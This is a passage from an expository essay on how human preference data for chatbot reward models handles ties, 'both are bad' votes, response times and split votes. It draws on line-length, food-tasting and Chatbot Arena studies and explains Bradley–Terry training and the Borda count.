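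The recent studies recorded both kinds of answer for each person, so the researchers could check this prediction. When a payment was above the average valuation, people who had stated roughly that amount took the safer option 63% of the time, as expected. When it was below the average, the rate should have been under 50% but was 55%. Unstable preferences could explain this, but it could also be that the assumptions didn't hold, since the valuations weren't symmetric around their average.

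A more detailed analysis, which assumed normally distributed preferences and errors, rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

Choices were also about twice as variable as valuations, measured by standard deviation. If preferences are stable, the extra variation must be noise, so a stated value locates a person's indifference point more precisely than a single choice does. O'Donoghue and colleagues still recommend collecting both, because the framing of a question may bias either answer. They argue that their results apply to any two options that people can both value and choose between. So if annotators tend to score reply B higher but pick reply A in direct comparisons, the developer needs to know how noisy each measure is before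 concluding that the annotators' preferences are unstable.

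## What people mean when they report a tie

A tie button separates indifferent people from careless ones only if people press it whenever they have no preference and at no other time. This is hard to check with chatbot replies, because nobody else knows how much an annotator values each one. Duffy and Smith avoided the problem by asking people to compare line lengths and paying them more for choosing a longer line.

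### Ties between lines of different lengths

Each of their 113 subjects judged 12 pairs of lines. One line in every pair was 240 pixels long, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Subjects could click back and forth between the lines for as long as they liked, but could see only one at a time. They judged every pair ten times. In five trials they had to choose a line, and in the other five they could also report a tie, which made the computer choose by coin flip. A trial paid

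$10 × (x − 210) / 30,

where x is the length of the chosen line in pixels, so each extra pixel was worth about 33 cents. Subjects received the payment for one randomly drawn trial of each kind. They knew that one line was always longer, so there was always a better answer.

| Difference in length | Difference in pay | Correct forced choices | Ties, with a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | $0.33 | 50% | 19% |
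| 4 pixels | $1.33 | 66% | 18% |
| 7 pixels | $2.33 | 74% | 15% |
| 15 pixels | $5.00 | 91% | 9% |
| 30 pixels | $10.00 | 99% | 2% |

When the lines differed by one pixel, subjects got 49.7% of forced choices right, no better than guessing. When they could also report a tie, they did so in only 105 of 565 answers, even though a coin flip would have cost them nothing on average. At 30 pixels, where a coin flip was worth $5 on average and the right answer $10, they reported 12 ties.

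Subjects didn't report ties consistently either. When a subject answered about the same pair five times, the answers included at least one tie in 518 cases but were all ties in only 3. No subject reported a tie in more than 29 of their 60 opportunities, and 21 subjects never reported one.

If subjects wanted more money, none was indifferent between the lines. A reported tie meant at most that they couldn't tell which was longer.

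### Noisy impressions and a threshold

Luce's semiorders can't explain these answers, because both the threshold and the utilities are fixed. A person should report a tie all five times if they can't notice a one-pixel difference, and never if they can.

A better explanation combines a threshold with the fluctuating impressions in Thurstone's model. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe a model of this kind for experiments on perception. (By "indecision" they mean that a difference is too small to judge, not that the options are incomparable.) In its simplest version, a person picks A if A's impression is better by more than δ, picks B if B's is better by more than δ, and otherwise reports a tie. The probability of a tie is then

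P(tie) = Φ((δ − Δu) / (s√2)) − Φ((−δ − Δu) / (s√2)).

If the options are equally good, Δu is 0 and the probability of reporting a tie depends only on the size of the threshold δ relative to the noise. The probability is 68% if δ equals s√2, the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. It is 19% if δ is a little under a quarter of that, because noise then usually makes one option seem better by more than δ.

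This model fits the totals from the line experiment quite well. With δ chosen to match the 19% of ties at one pixel, and the other utility gaps worked out from the forced choices, it predicts tie rates of 15% at 7 pixels, 8% at 15 and 2% at 30. The actual rates were 15%, 9% and 2%. But people can't all have the same threshold. If they did, almost nobody would have gone through 60 trials without reporting a tie, and 21 people did. Someone who reports many ties may therefore have a high threshold rather than unusually weak preferences.

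The threshold can also differ by side, so that a person needs a larger difference to pick the right-hand option than the left-hand one. That would explain why Duffy and Smith found ties about two percentage points more common when the longer line was on the right. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's model allows for this and for people pressing the wrong key. They still recommend offering a third answer, because forced guesses mix what people perceive with habits such as favouring the left. In simulations, the third answer made estimates of perception more accurate.

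In the line experiment, subjects probably had usable information on some of the trials they reported as ties. Comparing the two kinds of trial suggests that, at gaps of up to 7 pixels, subjects who reported a tie would have done no better than guessing if forced to choose. At larger gaps they would have chosen correctly about 71% of the time, though that estimate could be off by 20 points either way.

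### Risk aversion and trust in the coin

Subjects may also have pressed the button for reasons that had little to do with how close the lines looked. Duffy and Smith measured risk aversion with nine choices between a sure $5 and a gamble for $10, with the chance of winning rising from 10% to 90%. People who held out for better odds reported more ties. For each extra step they held out, their tie rate was 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points higher, and the average rate was 12%.

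Risk aversion alone doesn't give people a reason to choose the coin. Picking the line that looks longer is also a gamble between the same two payments, and it should win at least half the time. Duffy and Smith suggest that some subjects may have been averse to ambiguity and preferred a known 50% chance to the unknown chance that their own judgment was right. If so, the experiment overstates how often people thought the lines were equally good choices. It could also understate that frequency, because subjects who wanted to randomize could vary their own answers without using the button.

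The researchers also asked subjects whether the coin would pick the longer line more than, exactly or less than half the time. When the question was about other people's flips, each step towards thinking that the coin favoured the longer line went with 3.5 to 4.3 points more ties. Beliefs about subjects' own flips had little or no connection with ties once the analysis included the other measures. This is strange because only their own flips affected their pay, and it makes the result weak evidence about how trust in the coin affects ties.

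### When the options are identical

Food researchers have also tested the tie option by giving people two samples of the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with more than 2,000 people. In the experiments with potato crisps, only about 30% of answers were "no preference" when the form had one such option. The option's position on the form (first, second or third) made no significant difference.

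How often people use the option also depends on who they are. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave identical pairs of grapefruit juice to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. The Americans reported no preference 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. Two groups of annotators could therefore report ties at different rates even if they value the replies the same way.

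Researchers can use identical samples as a baseline. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, discuss an "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical samples in a given product category. Suppose 30% report no preference between identical crisps and 35% pick each sample. If two different crisps get 45% each and only 10% report no preference, the even split may come from two groups with opposite tastes. Careless people who always pick a crisp instead of reporting no preference could produce the same result, so repeated answers would still help distinguish the two explanations. Christensen and colleagues also show that one proposed test gives too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

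The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because annotators would see that two copies of the same text were identical. A developer could instead have them compare two replies from the same model to the same prompt, but one might really be better.

### Draws between chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or report a draw. The votes determine each model's rating. A draw moves the two ratings closer together, as in chess.

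Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. They studied about 160,000 comparisons from three arena datasets, where 30–40% of votes were draws. They predicted each vote from the models' ratings at the time, and then tried leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw. This made the predictions 1–3% more accurate in relative terms, even though the votes to predict still included draws. With the Elo rating system, for example, accuracy on a dataset of search tools rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

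Draws seemed to depend more on the query than on how close the models' ratings were. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries with a difficulty score of 0 and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity score of 0. Even in the tenth of battles with the largest rating gaps, draws were only 4–11% less likely.

Despite these results, the voters may still have been right to report a draw, because a vote concerns one pair of answers and a rating averages over many prompts. If two models of very different overall ability are asked for the capital of France, both will say Paris, and a voter can reasonably value the answers equally. GPT-4.1's labels are another limitation, since they may not match the voter's view of which questions are easy or objective.

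Other arena data do link draws to closeness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes for one model or the other. People reported ties more often when those votes split more evenly (the correlation between winning margin and tie rate was −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% for pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Lee measured closeness from each pair's own votes, which is more direct than comparing overall ratings and may partly explain the different result.

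Similar models also tie more often. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% of votes between unrelated models. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also had more ties. But when people did choose between versions of a model, their votes were more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry scores predicted. Where the predicted win rate was 70%, the actual rate was about 76%.

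The threshold model can explain both results if similar answers are easier to compare, which makes the comparison less noisy. Suppose δ is 0.24, Δu is 0.5 and the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of 1. People then report a tie 17% of the time and pick the better answer in 72% of their other votes. Halving the standard deviation raises the share of ties to 23% and the share of other votes for the better answer to 91%. Bakshi and colleagues left a combined model of this kind for later work, and their data can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between voters.

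### When both answers are bad

Arena voters could also say that both answers were bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that in a log of about 1.8 million battles, 18.7% of votes were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Together these make up about 36% of votes, so Tang and colleagues' draws probably include both kinds. Combining them could hide a link between query difficulty and ordinary ties, because a hard query may produce fewer ordinary ties but more "both are bad" votes.

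Chen and colleagues model "both are bad" as a judgment against a standard. If the voter sees the answers as having quality q(A) and q(B), and an acceptable answer needs quality r, they reject both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r.

A voter can prefer one option and still vote "both are bad", so that vote is not evidence of indifference. Suppose A has a quality of 5 and B a quality of 3. A voter with a standard of 4 picks A, while one with a standard of 6 rejects both, even though both voters think A is better.

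People chose "both are bad" more often over time. The researchers followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes over the whole period, and its share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ordinary ties barely changed, while the share of votes for one of the answers fell by 1.62 points a month. When people did choose an answer, they picked the stronger model about as often throughout 2024.

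The trend was only partly due to different people arriving. Among voters traceable in the log for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, although the log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. Newcomers were also harsher the later they first voted, by 1.25 points per month. Controlling for the language, content and estimated difficulty of the prompts made little difference.

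Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI improved. Across all battles, including those with newer models, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, when the log ends, even though the models had improved greatly. It is unclear from their data whether voters wanted better answers or noticed more flaws in the same ones. A developer who counted these votes as ties could think the gap between two models had narrowed when voters' standards had risen instead.

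### Finding out what a tie means

Chen and colleagues recommend a forced choice between answers, with a separate question about whether the answers are acceptable. This would reveal a preference between two bad answers, but the forced choice would still hide indifference. Allowing ties in the comparison and keeping the separate question would reveal both.

Someone who reports a tie between the two replies to the panicking user could mean several things, and a developer would need different follow-ups to tell them apart.

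| What the person might mean | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|
| The replies are equally good | Fix the clumsy phrase in A and see whether they now pick it |
| The difference is too small to judge | Ask again later and see whether they now pick one |
| A is more useful, B is kinder, and they can't weigh the two | Ask about usefulness and kindness separately |
| Neither reply is good enough | Ask whether each reply is acceptable |
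| They would rather not judge | Offer a way to skip the question |

Extra buttons would be quicker than follow-up questions, but they can change how people answer. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the share of such answers rose from about 30% to as much as 60%, although the samples were still identical. A developer who splits the tie button into "equal" and "can't compare" may therefore get more ties in total from the same annotators judging the same replies.

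## What response times add

A developer can also record how long each answer takes, which requires no extra work from the people answering. A hundred people who click within a second and a hundred who hesitate for a minute may both split fifty-fifty, but probably for different reasons.

### Close decisions take longer

People usually decide faster when the options differ more in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite evidence of this from choices of favourite colours, choices between lotteries or between earlier and later payments, and tasks as simple as saying which of two numbers is larger. A conference abstract published by the American Economic Association reports the same pattern among eBay sellers. They accept good offers and reject bad ones quickly, but take hours longer to reject good offers or accept bad ones.

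People tend to take longest to choose between options they value about equally, even though the choice then matters least. This is probably because it takes longer to discover that two options are about equally good than to recognize a clear preference. A slow answer therefore suggests that the options are close in value. A fast answer is harder to interpret, because a careless guess can be as quick as a choice based on a strong preference.

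### When the less popular option is better

Random errors can make someone choose the option that is worse on average most of the time. Suppose that on six days out of ten a user prefers the blunt reply A by 1 unit of utility. On the other four days the user needs comfort and prefers the warm reply B by 3 units. The user chooses A 60% of the time, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

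In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-20 chance of 20. The person values an amount *x* at *x*^α, where α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The lottery's advantage is then 20^(α − 1) − 1. It is negative whenever α is below 1, so the person takes the sure payment 60% of the time. But the advantage ranges from −0.83 to 2.31 and averages about 0.05 in the lottery's favour. An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the sure payment had the higher utility.

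Response times can reveal the asymmetry. Every difference larger than 0.83 favours the lottery, so if larger differences lead to faster choices, the fastest fifth of all choices will be for the lottery.

### A condition on the times

Suppose a person picks x over y with probability *p*. Let F_x(t) be the share of their x choices that take no longer than time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if

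F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, for any deadline, the person must have picked x within it at least as often as y. If p = 0.6, the ratio p / (1 − p) is 1.5. So if 20% of the x choices take under five seconds, at most 30% of the y choices may.

The proof assumes that people choose faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger. The choices made by a given deadline are then those where the difference exceeded some size. If x has been chosen more often than y by every deadline, differences above any given size favour x at least as often as y, so the average difference can't favour y.

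In the lottery example, the sure payment is chosen more often overall but less often by the early deadlines, so the condition fails and the analyst can't conclude that the sure payment is better. The analyst can't conclude that the lottery is better either, because with no deadline F_x and F_y both equal 1 and the condition reduces to p being at least one half, while the lottery is chosen less than half the time. Response times can therefore support the majority choice or cast doubt on it, but this test can't show that the less frequent choice is preferred.

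Response times are most useful when the choices split evenly. At p = 1/2 the ratio is 1, so if the person's choices of B are faster than their choices of A at every point in the distribution, B has the higher utility. If the two distributions of times are identical, the condition holds in both directions, and A and B have equal utility. This inference doesn't require assuming that the errors are symmetric.

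The result does need other assumptions:

- The random errors average zero, and the possible utility differences form a range without gaps.
- The time depends on the size of the momentary difference and not on which option it favours.
- A larger difference always means a faster choice.

The condition still works if unrelated noise, such as a slow internet connection, affects the times. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that when there are only two options, some model of this kind fits any combination of choices and times. So data on a single pair can't reveal whether the assumptions are true.

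Someone who clicks at random picks A and B equally often and equally fast, so the test classes them as indifferent whatever their preferences. If a researcher pools the answers of two equally large camps with equally strong, opposing preferences, the test also classes the group as indifferent. The group's *average* utilities are indeed equal, but nobody in it is indifferent.

If errors are symmetric, response times can also predict choices between options the person has never compared. Suppose the person picks A over a third reply, C, 80% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. These rates alone don't show that A is better than B, because one pair may be noisier than the other. Response times can help if they are compared at the percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the rate at which the person picks the option over C. This is the time within which the person made the fastest 25% of their choices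 of A over C, and the fastest 67% of their choices of B over C. If A's time is shorter, its lead over C is larger, so A is better than B. Comparing average times would not be reliable. In the version of their study published in 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the accuracy of their predictions remarkable.

### The drift-diffusion model

These tests need many answers to the same question. Developers usually have one or a few, so they need a more specific model of how people decide. Psychologists most often use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate v, with random fluctuations whose variance is 1 per unit of time. The person picks the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches −a. The drift v represents the difference in utility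 between the options, and the barrier a represents caution.

The probability of picking the first option is

1 / (1 + e^(−2av)),

and the mean decision time is

(a/v) · tanh(av), or a² when v = 0.

Here tanh(av) is the probability of picking the first option minus the probability of picking the second. The formula for the mean time comes from calculating the average final evidence in two ways. This average equals v times the mean time, because evidence accumulates at rate v, and it also equals a · tanh(av), because the evidence always ends at a or −a.

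The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, so in this model people choose more precisely when they wait for more evidence. The table compares two people whose choices look the same.

| | Careful, nearly indifferent | Hasty, stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier a | 2 | 0.5 |
| Drift v | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Picks the better option | 60% | 60% |
| Mean decision time | 3.9 | 0.25 |

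The second person's preference is four times as strong. Choices alone can't show this because they depend only on the product av, but adding response times makes it possible to calculate v. If each choice is coded as 1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time is v/a, which is 0.05 for the careful person and 0.8 for the hasty one. The choice rate gives av = 0.2 for both. Multiplying av by v/a gives v², so v is 0.1 for the careful person and 0.4 for the hasty one.

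This removes the scale confound only by fixing the noise in the evidence at 1. If a person's drift, barrier and noise (measured as a standard deviation) were all twice as large, their choices and response times would be the same. Comparing v between two people therefore assumes that their evidence is equally noisy.

When choices split evenly, response times can help distinguish indifferent people from two firm camps with opposite preferences. In the model, with a barrier of a = 2, indifferent people take 4 units of time on average, while two camps with drifts of 2 and −2 take 1. But indifferent people with a lower barrier, a = 1, would also take 1 unit on average, so the developer needs to know how cautious people are. The model also doesn't account for indecisiveness. Someone who can't weigh usefulness against kindness may hesitate for as long as someone who finds the replies equally good.

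### Reward learning with times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimated preferences from the ratio of average choice to average response time. A bandit is a learning system that decides which question to ask next, here to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. The researchers assumed that utility is a weighted sum of an option's known features, calculated the ratio for each pair of options, and fitted the weights by linear regression. This recovers the weights divided by a, which is enough to rank the options.

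They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then tested the method on answers simulated from those models. With response times, the method was consistently less likely to name the wrong favourite. These simulations show that the method works when people follow the model, but they don't test whether real people follow it.

The benefit came mainly from strong preferences. With a = 1, a person with v = 2 picks the better option 98% of the time, and one with v = 3 does so 99.8% of the time. It would be hard to tell these two people apart from a few dozen choices, but their mean times differ by almost a third, at 0.48 and 0.33. Near indifference, choices are more informative than times. As v rises from 0 to 0.2, the choice rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the mean time only falls from 1 to 0.99. So times can reveal how cautious a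 person is, but they are poor evidence for distinguishing exact indifference from a slight preference.

Reward models face a further difficulty, because their training data often contain each pair only once, which leaves no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, train one model to predict the mean time *m* for each pair, and a reward model to predict the drift v. With a = 1, the average choice equals v times the true mean time. The obvious approach is therefore to minimize the average of

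(c − v·m)²,

where c is the choice, coded as 1 or −1. But any error in *m* then carries over to v. Their robust version adds the recorded time T and a rough first estimate v₀ of the drift:

(c − (T − m)·v₀ − v·m)².

Suppose the true drift is 0.5, so the true mean time is 0.92, but the model predicts a mean time of *m* = 1.1. The obvious approach estimates a drift of 0.42, while the robust version, with a rough first estimate of v₀ = 0.45, gives 0.49. The robust version's remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in *m* and v₀, so it is small when both are fairly accurate.

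Sawarni and colleagues simulated all their choices and times. In one test, with 2,000 pairs and an unknown barrier, they compared the mean squared error in the rewards. When the barrier was 0.5, the error was 13.1 with choices alone and 9.3 with the robust method. When it was 2.5, the errors were 20.2 and 10.1. The robust method was also more accurate on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, where the preferences came from an existing scoring model rather than from people. But in the first test, the robust and obvious methods lost about the same amount of reward by picking the wrong option, and both lost less than choices alone.

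*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the response times, without a drift-diffusion model. It divides the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator, sorts each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger differences in score. A placeholder with a difference of zero is added at the bottom of each list, which pushes the model to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. When a group has only one comparison, the method is the same as Bradley–Terry. On simulated data, *ResponseRank* matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

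Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot replies. They suggest this may be because the times also included rating preference strength, judging several qualities and writing justifications. Ranking comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked better, and raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. That gain does not show whether response times help, and four annotators may disagree even when their preferences are strong.

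Real response times have helped predict simpler choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained the small language model GPT-2 to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, using data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. For people outside the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it saw four. In a separate simulation, response times improved predictions of unfamiliar preferences but made predictions of familiar ones slightly worse.

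### When people want different things

Pooling people with different preferences creates another problem for the ratio method. In the earlier example, 70 people prefer A by 3 units and 30 prefer B by 10, so the average favours B by 0.9. If everyone has a barrier of 1, the first group takes 0.33 units of time to choose on average and the second takes 0.1. Dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time wrongly gives a preference of about 1.5 for A.

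Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by converting each answer into an estimate of preference strength before averaging. With a barrier of 1, a choice made in 0.1 units of time counts as a preference of about 9, one made in 0.5 units as 1, and one made in 1 unit as 0.16. They chose these weights so that each person's expected estimate equals their true drift, whatever it is. In the example, the average would approach 0.9 in favour of B with more answers.

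This gets around the proof that no method can learn average utility from anonymous choices alone. Each person needs to answer only once. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) also combined choices with times, but its fast convergence for the drift-diffusion model required a known barrier. The 2026 method estimates the barrier from the fastest answers, assuming everyone has the same one.

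The researchers tested the response-time method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted weights on money and delay to each person, averaged them, and tried to recover this average from anonymous answers. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, reached 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The improvement was small because the choice-only method was already close.

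### Reading, distraction and haste

Judging chatbot replies takes much more reading than choosing between foods or payments. For a single pair, though, everybody reads the same two replies, A and B, and the condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still holds if reading delays choices of A and choices of B in the same way. It could fail if slow readers tended to prefer one of the replies.

Reward learning usually compares times across pairs, so the length of the text matters more. Without a correction, a strong preference between two essays could look weaker than a slight preference between two one-line answers. The methods deal with this in different ways:

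- Li and colleagues subtract a constant delay for each person. Leaving the delay in made little difference in their simulations, but there it did not vary with the question.
- Sawarni and colleagues also subtract a delay, and prove that a small mistake in it has little effect on the rewards. They acknowledge that the delay may depend on the text.
- Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate a constant delay from the data. For long replies, they suggest adding a feature to the drift. But a change in drift pushes people towards one reply, whereas extra reading slows down the choice of either.
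- Kaufmann and colleagues can compare times only among texts of similar length.

People also respond at different speeds. *ResponseRank* handles this by ranking each annotator's times separately. In simulations where groups worked at different speeds, a method that used the raw times did worse than one that used no times. Li and colleagues fit each person separately, which requires many answers from each person. Sawarni and colleagues assume a single reward function for everyone.

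Echenique and colleagues allow people to differ in their preferences but not in their caution. If barriers do vary, their estimate of the barrier approaches the lowest one in the group. For example, if most people have a barrier of 2 and a few have a barrier of 0.5, the method would use 0.5 for everyone. It would then give almost no weight to an answer that took even 1 unit of time, so the answers of the careful majority would hardly count.

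Distraction makes people look closer to indifferent than they are. An annotator who answers the phone halfway through a comparison will have a long response time, whatever they think of the replies. Ranking comparisons by response time limits the damage, because a ten-minute pause can only move one comparison to the bottom of the list. Li and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to identify inattentive answers, but response times would then lose much of their appeal, which is that they are free to collect. Sun and colleagues warn that reliable response times may be hard to collect.

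Haste has the opposite effect. A careless click after 0.1 units of time counts as a preference of 9 in the example above, far more than most considered answers. Random clicks in both directions cancel out on average, but they make the estimate much noisier and can distort the estimated barrier. People may also answer quickly when a choice is easy but matters little to them, such as the choice between reply A and a copy that fixes its clumsy phrase. Repeating some of the quickly answered questions would help identify the careless clicks.

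## How reward models treat a split vote

Few preference datasets include response times or show which answers came from the same person. A reward model usually learns only from a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Training on such data has to turn a split vote into a difference in scores, whatever caused the split.

### From an even vote to a trained chatbot

Suppose a share p of annotators choose reply A over reply B, and let d be the score gap r(A) − r(B). Bradley–Terry training minimizes

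−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) = p, or

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

When the vote is even, p = 0.5 and the reward gap d is 0, because votes for A raise the gap as much as votes for B lower it. The result is the same whether people are indifferent or firmly divided.

The next stage trains the language model to score well, with a penalty of weight λ for moving away from its starting point. If training fully succeeds, the odds of writing A instead of B become

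new odds = starting odds × e^(d/λ).

When d = 0, training doesn't change the odds. If the starting model wrote the blunt reply A three times as often as the warm reply B, the trained model does too, for any λ. DPO produces the same odds under the same ideal conditions.

If everyone is indifferent, users lose nothing from this. Now suppose there are two equal camps, one preferring the blunt reply and the other the warm one, and each values its preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0. If the policy keeps the starting model's odds of three to one in favor of the blunt reply, the blunt camp gets the reply it wants 75% of the time and the warm camp 25%. Average utility is 0.5, as it would be with any other mixture of the two replies, so no single policy could do better on average. But the starting model's odds determine which camp does better, and giving each camp the reply it prefers would raise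 the average to 1.

The loss is larger if one group cares more. If half the users prefer A by 1 and half prefer B by 10, and they always pick what they prefer, the vote is still even. Always writing B would give users 5 on average, but writing A three times as often as B gives them about 1.6.

A developer may have a reason to prefer one of two replies with the same average value to users. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Anyone who wants to avoid serving some people badly would choose the first, but users split evenly between the two and the reward model gives them equal scores.

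### When the smaller side cares more

An uneven vote can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer reply A, valuing it at 1 and reply B at 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A, even though average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

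The table shows what training does to a model that starts out writing the two replies equally often.

| Model | Writes A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2.30 |
| Trained on the votes, λ = 1 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Trained on the votes, λ = 0.1 | 98% | 0.66 |
| Trained on true average utilities, λ = 1 | 3% | 3.89 |

Training on the votes leaves users worse off than no training, and a weaker penalty increases the harm. Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimization can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model. They also note that when several people vote on a pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice and discard the other votes as noise. A 60–40 vote then looks unanimous, and even an evenly split population produces a firm label whenever an odd number of people vote.

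Some noise would help here. If people choose by the logistic rule with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always pick B. A's share falls to 44%, and the learned gap now favours B. People make more errors when they care less, so errors carry some information about strength of preference. In this example, B wins the vote if β is below about 1.6.

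Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant.

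Average utility is a debatable standard. It requires comparing one person's 10 with another's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who prefers majority rule should choose it deliberately, and standard training doesn't follow majority rule either when there are more than two replies.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

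Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the utility of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the annotator's identity, income or mood, or the criterion they were told to apply. z can also be a random error in judging each option, so Thurstone's model is a special case.

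Reward models treat noise and diversity alike because in both cases they must give each option one score, although the answers depend on a variable, z, that the model can't see. With anonymous data, the model can learn about z only through its effect on the vote shares. If two options are tied for a given z, each counts as winning half the time, so indifference can't be distinguished in the average either.

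Their theorem shows which average results. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating another option drawn at random. The theorem states that Bradley–Terry training gives a higher score to a than to b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof:

1. At the best fit, each option's average *predicted* win rate equals its average *actual* win rate. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit.
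2. An option with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate.
3. So the scores rank options by their average actual win rate, which is the Borda count.

The proof assumes that every option can have any score. Real reward models must score all replies with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this restriction makes a model rank a reply above one that every annotator prefers to it.

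With two options, the Borda count follows the majority. With three, it can differ from both the majority and average utility. In a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values Z at 2. Everyone who values Y at 1 values X at 0.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
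| Beats X | – | 40% | 40% |
| Beats Y | 60% | – | 10% |
| Beats Z | 60% | 90% | – |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has the highest average utility and wins a majority against each rival, yet training ranks Y first because nearly everyone prefers Y to Z. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores predict that X beats Y 46% of the time, but the actual rate is 60%.

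An option's Borda count is its average percentile in people's individual rankings, which is why strong preferences affect it so little. Once a reply is someone's favourite, liking it even more can't raise its percentile. Halpern and colleagues say the result favours broad acceptability, at the risk of blandness.

The ranking also depends on which other replies annotators see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two equally large groups. One values A at 6 and B at 1, and the other values A at 3 and B at 9. B has the higher average and, with logistic choices, wins 50.2% of the vote against A. If annotators also see a reply C that everyone values at 2, A beats C 86% of the time and B beats it only 63% of the time, so training puts A above B even though neither group values A or B any differently.

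The researchers tested 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions for the same sensitivity, using the responses to estimate how much each group valued each answer. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. More data would not solve this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

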